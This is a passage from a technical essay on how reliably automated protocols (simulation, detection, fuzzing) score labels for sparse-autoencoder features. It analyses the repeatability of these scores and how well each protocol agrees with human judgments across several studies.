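where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's score across conditions. If every feature keeps its score, the ICC is 1. If a feature's score moves as much between runs as features differ from each other, it is 0.5. An ICC near 0 means that one run says almost nothing about the next, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. The researchers count anything under 0.5 as poor. The table gives the value for Pythia and then for Apertus.

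| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Draw | -0.02 / -0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Purity behaves much like simulation, with good values for wording and none for draws.

They call detection the most stable score because it is above 0.5 in all four cells for explainer and wording and has the best value for corpus in both models. Simulation is above 0.5 in three of the four cells and fuzzing in none. Detection is still poor in absolute terms when the texts change, and it fails every test of corpus and draw by their own threshold.

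Fuzzing does best across draws, but even its 0.35 is poor. The researchers object most to how much its scores change with wording. A paraphrase keeps the original label's meaning and the test texts stay the same, so the score should hardly change. That holds for simulation and detection, but most of the variance in fuzzing scores comes from the change of wording. The researchers conclude that nobody should use fuzzing alone. Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and scored them, and its own wording might have been easier for it to interpret. But when GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia, fuzzing still got only 0.33, against 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection.

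This verdict may apply to one version of fuzzing more than to the method as a whole. The study's average fuzzing scores lie between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance, whereas Paulo and colleagues report a median of 0.76. If all the scores are near 0.5, the features hardly differ in score, so $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is tiny and the ICC is low regardless of the labels' quality. The study describes a fuzzing test on tokens within activating texts, which resembles EleutherAI's 2024 version. The scorer failed to reject the wrong marks in that version, and such a failure would probably lower repeatability.

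The small test sets are a problem for detection too. Each feature has at most ten activating texts and ten random ones, so a single verdict changes the score by 0.05. Across draws, the detection scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06, or about one verdict. If the scorer rejects all ten negatives and accepts each positive with a probability of one quarter, the expected score is 0.625, close to the averages in the study, and chance alone gives a standard deviation of 0.07. Sampling noise could then explain the whole spread between features, which fits an ICC of 0.18 or less.

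Simulation has a different problem, in that its average score over all features varied widely between draws. For Pythia, the averages in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and -0.12. For Apertus, they were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and -0.13. Independent random draws wouldn't move the average of more than 150 features by that much, let alone in the same pattern for two different models. Something in each draw probably affected all the features together, for instance a random seed that picked texts of the same rank for every feature. A shift that affects all features equally lowers the ICC without changing their order, so the ICCs across draws may make simulation look worse than it is.

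For example, all five draws for one Pythia feature that fires on algebra led to nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The simulation scores ranged from -0.18 to 0.73, while detection gave 0.65 every time. The study also prompts the simulator for one number per text instead of one per token, so it computes each correlation from few data points. In Chen's token-level test with another scorer, simulation scores from two sets of texts had a rank correlation of 0.73.

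### Whether the same features come out on top

Someone who wants to study the ten best-explained features cares less about the average score than about whether the same ten would come up again. The researchers measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of features that appear in both top tens divided by the number that appear in either. They divided the index by the value expected from random selection, so a result of 1 means the overlap is no greater than chance. The table again lists the results for Pythia first, then Apertus.

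| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.7 / 1.0 | 4.3 / 9.2 | 2.8 / 1.7 |
| Draw | 0.8 / 1.0 | 2.1 / 1.0 | 6.2 / 4.5 |
| Explainer | 12.2 / 6.1 | 2.6 / 6.1 | 8.6 / 8.6 |
| Wording | 28.2 / 43.8 | 42.9 / 43.8 | 9.3 / 12.1 |

These multiples look large because two random top tens from about 250 features share only 0.4 features on average. For Pythia, detection's 42.9 means that nine of the ten features stay in the top ten when the wording changes, and fuzzing's 9.3 means that three do. Fuzzing's 6.2 across draws, the best value in its row, corresponds to about two features out of ten. Even that may be too high, because 6.2 lies above the confidence interval of 3.5 to 5.7, and the researchers advise relying on the interval. Simulation's overlap across draws is no better than chance, so its ranking is unstable even if the shift in its averages is an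 artefact.

Detection's ICC for explainers on Pythia was 0.75, yet only about one feature in ten was in both top tens. A score with an ICC this high can separate good features from bad ones fairly well over the whole set and still be unable to order the ones at the top.

Instability across corpora is partly legitimate, because a feature may respond to different things in code and in encyclopedia articles. One Pythia feature got a label about bacterial species on the Pile and one about computer viruses on GitHub code, with simulation scores of 0.87 and 0.79 respectively. Both labels probably describe part of a broader feature for viruses and infections, and neither would score well on the other's texts. But agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text, and differences in subject can't easily explain that.

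Autoencoder design accounted for at most 2% of the variance in any score on Pythia and at most 15% on Apertus. Corpus and draw together accounted for 63% or more of the variance in detection. A small difference between two papers' average scores is therefore more likely to come from their texts than from their autoencoders.

### Why noise limits agreement between protocols

Low repeatability puts a ceiling on how well a score can agree with anything else. The study doesn't take this step, but it follows from a standard result in the theory of measurement. If $R_X$ and $R_Y$ are the repeatabilities of two scores, and their random errors are independent, then

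$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_X R_Y}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation the scores would have without noise. Since $r_{\text{true}}$ can't exceed 1, the observed correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{R_X R_Y}$.

With the Pythia values for draws, the ceiling on the correlation between detection and fuzzing is $\sqrt{0.18 \times 0.35} = 0.25$. Even if the two protocols measured the same quality, scores from single draws would put about 42% of feature pairs in opposite order. Two draws of detection would order about 44% of pairs differently. Both rates are higher than the 23% that the data of Paulo and colleagues imply for detection against fuzzing.

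The experiment by Paulo and colleagues must therefore have been much less noisy than the repeatability study. They found a Pearson correlation of 0.74 between the two scores, so by the same formula the geometric mean of the two repeatabilities must be at least 0.74 if the errors are independent. The errors may not be independent, because both protocols scored the same label, perhaps on some of the same contexts. An unusual sample that raised one score would then raise the other, and the correlation would overstate the agreement. But the larger test sets explain a good part of the difference in noise, since Paulo and colleagues used 200 contexts per label and the repeatability study used 20.

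More data raise the ceiling at a predictable rate. The average of $n$ independent runs with repeatability $R$ has a repeatability of

$$R_n = \frac{nR}{1 + (n-1)R}$$

Averaging ten draws would raise the repeatability of detection from 0.18 to 0.68 on Pythia and from 0.07 to 0.43 on Apertus. Fuzzing would reach 0.84 and 0.66. The highest correlation the two scores could then reach on Pythia would be 0.76, close to what Paulo and colleagues observed. Detection is cheap enough for this. Ten runs over 100,000 features would cost $5,880, based on their estimate of $588 per run for Llama 70B. Simulation costs six times as much per run, and averaging would not help if its repeatability really is zero.

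*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends repeating the evaluation with several draws before interpreting a difference in scores, and treating the results with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap between the top features is less than twice chance. The same check would help explain disagreements between protocols. Detection and simulation rank about 35% of pairs in opposite orders in the 800-label comparison, and without repeated runs of both, we can't tell how much of that is noise and how much comes from testing different things.

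## Which rankings best match human judgment

A protocol can score labels consistently and still favour the wrong ones, so researchers compare its scores with human judgments. Paulo and Belrose treat human evaluation as the gold standard for interpretability, and trust a language model's judgments only as far as they agree with people's.

The human judgments come from people who rated model-written labels, did the scorer's job themselves, or wrote their own labels. Only some of this evidence helps show which protocol ranks labels best.

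### Ratings of 81 labels

Paulo and colleagues compared all five text-based protocols with human ratings of 81 labels. The raters judged the labels on 700 contexts, with at least five per label and eight or nine on average. They rated each label on each context from 1 to 4, where 1 meant "Explanation not related to the text", 2 meant "Explanation vaguely related to the text", 3 meant "Incomplete explanation but present in the text", and 4 meant that the explanation "describes the activation of the tokens". A label's human score is its average rating across its contexts.

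The table gives the Spearman correlation between the human scores and each protocol's scores. Paulo and colleagues report only these correlations. The intervals and the last column are approximations derived from them.

| Protocol | Correlation with raters | Approximate 95% interval | Label pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.56 to 0.79 | 25% |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.72 | 29% |
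| Detection | 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.72 | 29% |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.13 to 0.52 | 38% |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.50 | 39% |

The last column uses the same normal approximation as the comparison between protocols. The intervals come from Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale of correlations so that the sampling error is about the same everywhere. For a correlation $r$ over $n$ labels, the interval is

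$$\tanh\!\Big(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\Big)$$

For fuzzing, $\operatorname{artanh}(0.69)$ is 0.848, and with 81 labels the margin is 0.222. This gives an interval of 0.626 to 1.070, which transforms back to 0.56 to 0.79. The formula is for Pearson correlations, so Spearman intervals should be a little wider.

The intervals for fuzzing and detection overlap a lot, but overlap is a crude check because both correlations use the same ratings of the same labels. A test for two correlations that share a variable is more sensitive. It uses the correlation between the two protocols, which for fuzzing and detection was 0.73 over the larger set of 800 labels. If fuzzing and detection matched the raters equally well, a gap as large as the observed one would appear in about one sample in ten. For fuzzing and simulation, it would appear in about one in eight.

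Fuzzing and detection both have much firmer leads over embedding. Chance would produce each lead in fewer than one sample in 1,000, even though the intervals for detection and embedding overlap slightly. The data therefore support two groups, with fuzzing, simulation and detection ahead of surprisal and embedding, but they don't establish an order within either group. If fuzzing is better than detection by 0.10, about 230 labels would give an 80% chance of finding the difference.

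Paulo and colleagues don't say how many people did the rating or how well they agreed. This makes the absolute figures hard to interpret, because inconsistent raters lower a correlation just as a noisy protocol does. If the human scores had a repeatability of 0.7, even a protocol that measured exactly what the raters were looking for would reach only $\sqrt{0.7} = 0.84$, and fuzzing's 0.69 would be 0.82 without the raters' noise. But this noise lowers all five correlations by the same factor, so it can't explain why embedding and surprisal trail the others.

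The correlation of 0.69 is further evidence that the version of fuzzing Paulo and colleagues used was more stable than the one tested in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, which found fuzzing unreliable. A score can't correlate with independent ratings more strongly than the square root of its own repeatability, so a correlation of 0.69 requires a repeatability of at least 0.48. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found lower values than that for fuzzing in every case.

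### Why these ratings resemble fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues don't say whether the raters also saw texts that didn't activate the feature. The highest rating refers to token activations, so the scale seems to assume that the text activates the feature. They based the scale on a rubric from Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, in which a language model rates how relevant a label is to a text and its activations.

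If the raters saw only activating texts, their ratings measure a label's recall but not its precision. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng describe this design, in which people judge whether a label fits strongly activating inputs, as perhaps the most common way to evaluate neuron explanations. They show that the resulting score is the share of activating inputs that fit the label, so it stays the same however many non-activating inputs the label wrongly covers.

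The example is a neuron that fires on pets. The test set has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the first three.

| Label | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

A rater who sees only the three activating images would accept "animal" as readily as "pet". The rater would have to see the bear, the monkey or the flamingo, and know that the neuron doesn't activate on them, to learn that "animal" is too broad.

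A four-point scale allows finer judgments than a yes-or-no question. A rater might give "animal" a 2 or a 3 because it seems vague, or might notice after several texts that the label omits a condition they all share. But a rater who sees only activating texts can't know whether that condition matters. The label "the word 'stop'" seems to fully describe the marked token in "Please don't stop the music now" unless the rater knows that the feature doesn't activate on "stop" in "bus stop".

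The constructed "stop" example shows how such ratings would order labels. Suppose raters see the four activating contexts with "stop" marked. The ratings below are invented but follow the wording of the scale, and the fuzzing and detection scores are the ideal reader's.

| Label | "don't" texts | "won't" texts | Average rating | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the word "stop" | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
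| B: "stop" after "don't" | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C: "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D: "don't" or "won't" before "stop" | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The human ratings rank the labels in the same order as fuzzing, with A and C tied at the top, then B, then D. Detection instead ties D with C and A with B. The ratings match fuzzing because a rater and a fuzzing scorer do nearly the same thing. Each sees a text with its active tokens marked and decides whether the label fits the marks. Both also fail to penalise label A for being too broad.

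Part of fuzzing's lead in the 81-label study may therefore come from its similarity to the raters' task, though Paulo and Belrose acknowledge that the raters and scorers were not doing exactly the same task. Fuzzing best matches human opinion about whether a label fits the marked tokens of an activating text, but it might not be the best match for opinion about where a feature will fire in new text, which is closer to what detection tests.

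A fairer standard would include texts that nearly match the label but where the feature doesn't fire. Suppose the raters also read "The bus stop is around the corner", learned that the feature doesn't fire there, and judged whether each label wrongly predicts that it does. Label A would lose points and label C would not. The choice of these texts matters as much for raters as for detection, because random ones would seldom contain "stop".

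### Finding the odd text out

Paulo and Belrose's test gives a second human ranking without using labels. A person sees five texts with marked tokens and has to find the one that doesn't activate the feature. In the other four, the marks show where the feature fires. The odd one out comes from texts that activate other features, and its marks fall on random tokens.

The researchers did the test themselves on 105 features from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, with 10 to 20 sets of texts for most features. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Their accuracy averaged 64% overall and 78% on texts with the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

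They then compared human accuracy on each feature with the fuzzing and detection scores of the feature's label. The Pearson correlation was 0.77 for fuzzing and 0.48 for detection, and an appendix table gives the same figures for 112 features. Fisher's transformation gives confidence intervals of about 0.68 to 0.84 for fuzzing and 0.32 to 0.62 for detection, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Unlike in the first comparison, fuzzing clearly correlated better with human accuracy than detection did.

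The similarity between tasks is a problem here too. The odd text has random marks, like a negative in the later version of fuzzing, and a person can find it by noticing that its marked words don't belong with the others. The detection scorer doesn't see the marks. They seem to matter, because the encoder agreed much better with people after training on marked texts. So in both comparisons where fuzzing comes first, people probably had the same kind of information as the fuzzing scorer.

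The test also measures something other than label quality, because a person can find the odd text by recognising a pattern in the feature's activations, whether or not anyone has described it. A feature with an obvious pattern and a bad label gets high human accuracy and a low fuzzing score, and the low score would be correct. A correlation of 0.77 shows that features with clear patterns tend to have labels that score well, but not whether fuzzing would pick the better of two labels for one feature.

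In this study, two people did the test on 40 features, and their accuracies correlated at 0.87, although each feature had only three to five sets of texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracies correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's, so a model's match to "human judgment" can depend on which person it is compared with. On the full set, the people mostly did better than the model, so the model evidently wasn't relying on patterns too obscure for people to see.

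### People in the scorer's place

Other studies test the scorer model by having people do the same task and comparing their answers with the model's or with the correct answers. If people and the model agree, a low score is probably not due to scorer error.

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a training penalty that discourages an autoencoder from spreading one concept over several features. They evaluate its features with a form of detection in which GPT-5-mini reads a label and 15 new texts and lists the texts on which the feature should fire. To check the model's answers, they paid three people with high-school-level English to do the same task for 30 features of Gemma 2 2B.

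The annotators did more than the scorer does, because they also wrote the explanations. For each feature, they read activating texts with the active words marked, summarised the pattern in a sentence of up to 30 words, and then used that sentence to pick out the new texts that should activate the feature. Each annotator made 450 predictions.

| Annotator | Predictions that match GPT-5-mini's | Correlation of feature scores |
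|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 96.7% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 97.6% | 0.86 |
| Average | 97.3% | 0.74 |

The match rate is far above chance. If a third of the texts activate a feature, two judges who each accept a third of the texts at random agree on only 56% of them. The match rate also helps explain why scores stay below 1. GPT-5-mini's average score was about 0.92 in the paper's main evaluation, so it misjudged roughly 8 texts in 100. If that also holds for these 30 features, the annotators were right on at most 2.7 of those 8, because any text that only one side judged correctly is a mismatch. At least two thirds of the model's errors were therefore errors for the annotators too. The annotators worked from their own labels, so bad wording in the explainer's labels can't have caused these shared errors. Some features probably activate, or fail to activate, where no reader of the examples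 would expect it.

The correlation in the last column, which compares the features' scores from a human with those from the model, is more relevant for rankings. It is only moderate because the scores are so close together. A match of 97.3% means that the human and the model disagree on 0.4 texts per feature on average, but with 15 texts, one changed verdict moves a score by 0.07. That is enough to change the features' order when most score between 0.8 and 1. With 30 features, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.74 runs from about 0.52 to 0.87, so the differences between annotators could well be noise.

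The study supports using GPT-5-mini as a judge for detection. The correlation compares two complete procedures, from reading the examples to judging new texts. The study doesn't test whether people and the model would rank the same labels alike, because each annotator wrote new ones. It also doesn't test whether detection ranks labels better than fuzzing does, since the annotators did only detection.

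Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained autoencoders on embeddings of medical texts to explain a search system's results, so their features fire on whole passages rather than tokens. They had five medical experts judge the features' model-written labels. The experts read a label and a passage, then rated how likely the feature was to fire on the passage, from 1 ("Definitely not") to 4 ("Definitely yes"). There were 30 features and 30 passages, 15 of which activated the feature in question.

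The experts' average ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with whether the feature fired, and an AUROC of 0.92. The experts classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly. The three they got wrong all activated the feature, so the labels, if anything, led them to expect too few activations. With only 30 passages, the 95% interval around the 90% accuracy runs from about 74% to 97%.

The correlation of 0.81 measures agreement with the features' real activations, not with a language-model scorer, so it is a different quantity from the annotators' 0.74 in the study by Jin and colleagues. It also isn't comparable with the correlation of 0.44 that Bouchacourt and Brison report between their language-model scorer and the same kind of labels. The 0.44 is an average over many features, each with at most six texts, while the experts' 0.81 pools five people's answers about features drawn at random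 from the 60 with the highest scores.

That selection also limits what the study can show about rankings. The study confirms that experts can use labels that a model rated highly, but testing the ranking would also require checking whether they fail on labels with low scores. The study also appears to use only one passage per feature, so individual labels have no human score to compare with their automatic scores.

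### Labels that people write

The third source of evidence is human-written labels. Paulo and colleagues had a person label 100 features. The human labels had the highest median scores on simulation and embedding, and were about level with the best model's labels on fuzzing and detection. This could count in favour of simulation and embedding, if a good protocol should score human labels highly.

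The argument assumes that the human labels were better, which nobody tested independently. It also conflicts with the ratings, since embedding is one of the two protocols that favour the human labels but has the lowest agreement with the raters of all five protocols. Embedding may favour those labels only because the person's wording suits its encoder.

Blind ratings could settle which rankings best match human judgment. Raters would see several labels for the same feature, some written by a person and some by models, without knowing which were which. Lee and colleagues used blind ratings this way to compare explainer prompts. Using them to compare the protocols would also fill a gap in the 81-label study, which compares labels for different features and so can't show which protocol picks the best of several labels for the same feature. Rating three labels for each of 81 features, on eight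 or nine contexts per label, would take about 2,100 ratings.

### What a human test of steering would need

None of these comparisons covers intervention scoring. In the closest test, Liu and colleagues had two researchers with experience in SAE interpretation rate the descriptions that their agent, DAFI, wrote for 40 features. Each description explains how a feature's triggers connect to its effects under steering. The raters saw neither the automatic scores nor each other's ratings.

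Ratings from the two human raters had Spearman correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the Functional score, a grade from 1 to 5 that a language-model judge gives the same descriptions. The raters agreed with the judge on whether a description passes for 38 and 37 of the 40 features. With so few features, the 95% intervals for the two correlations are wide, together spanning about 0.61 to 0.89.

This is good evidence that the judge grades such descriptions much as specialists do. But both the judge and the raters assessed whether a description explains the link convincingly. A reader can find the link between tourism and "Malibu" convincing without checking whether the description predicts what the model will write on a new prompt. The study also compares human ratings with only one score, so it can't show whether that score ranks features better than another would.

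Testing intervention scoring against human judgment would require raters to read text that the subject model wrote under steering.

1. The rater reads a label, a prompt and two continuations of the prompt, one with steering and one without, in random order and with nothing to show which is which.
2. The rater grades how well the label describes each continuation, from 1 to 4.
3. The grade for the steered text minus the grade for the unsteered text is the gain for that prompt.
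4. The average gain over a feature's prompts is the label's human score.

Suppose the label is "reputation" and the prompt is "The committee met on Tuesday and". If the steered text mentions the committee's good name and the unsteered text describes the agenda, the grades might be 4 and 1, for a gain of 3. After "The company tried to restore its", the model may well write "reputation" without steering. Both continuations would then get a 4, for a gain of 0. So the human score would have the same weakness as the automatic one when the prompt already leads to the feature's usual effect.

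The raters would also need the two controls that Paulo and colleagues used for the automatic score, shuffled labels and random directions. Each feature should have one label for its triggers and another for its effects, because the existing comparison with fuzzing changed both the label and the protocol. Fuzzing and detection would then have to score the same labels, so that all the protocols could be compared on their agreement with the same raters.

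Such a study would be larger than any human comparison so far, but not impractical. If a label's gain has a standard deviation of one point across prompts, the standard error of its average is 0.32 with ten prompts and 0.18 with 30. With 100 labels, 30 prompts and two continuations per prompt, raters would give 6,000 grades, compared with 700 ratings in the 81-label study. Each continuation would be eight tokens long and take only seconds to read.
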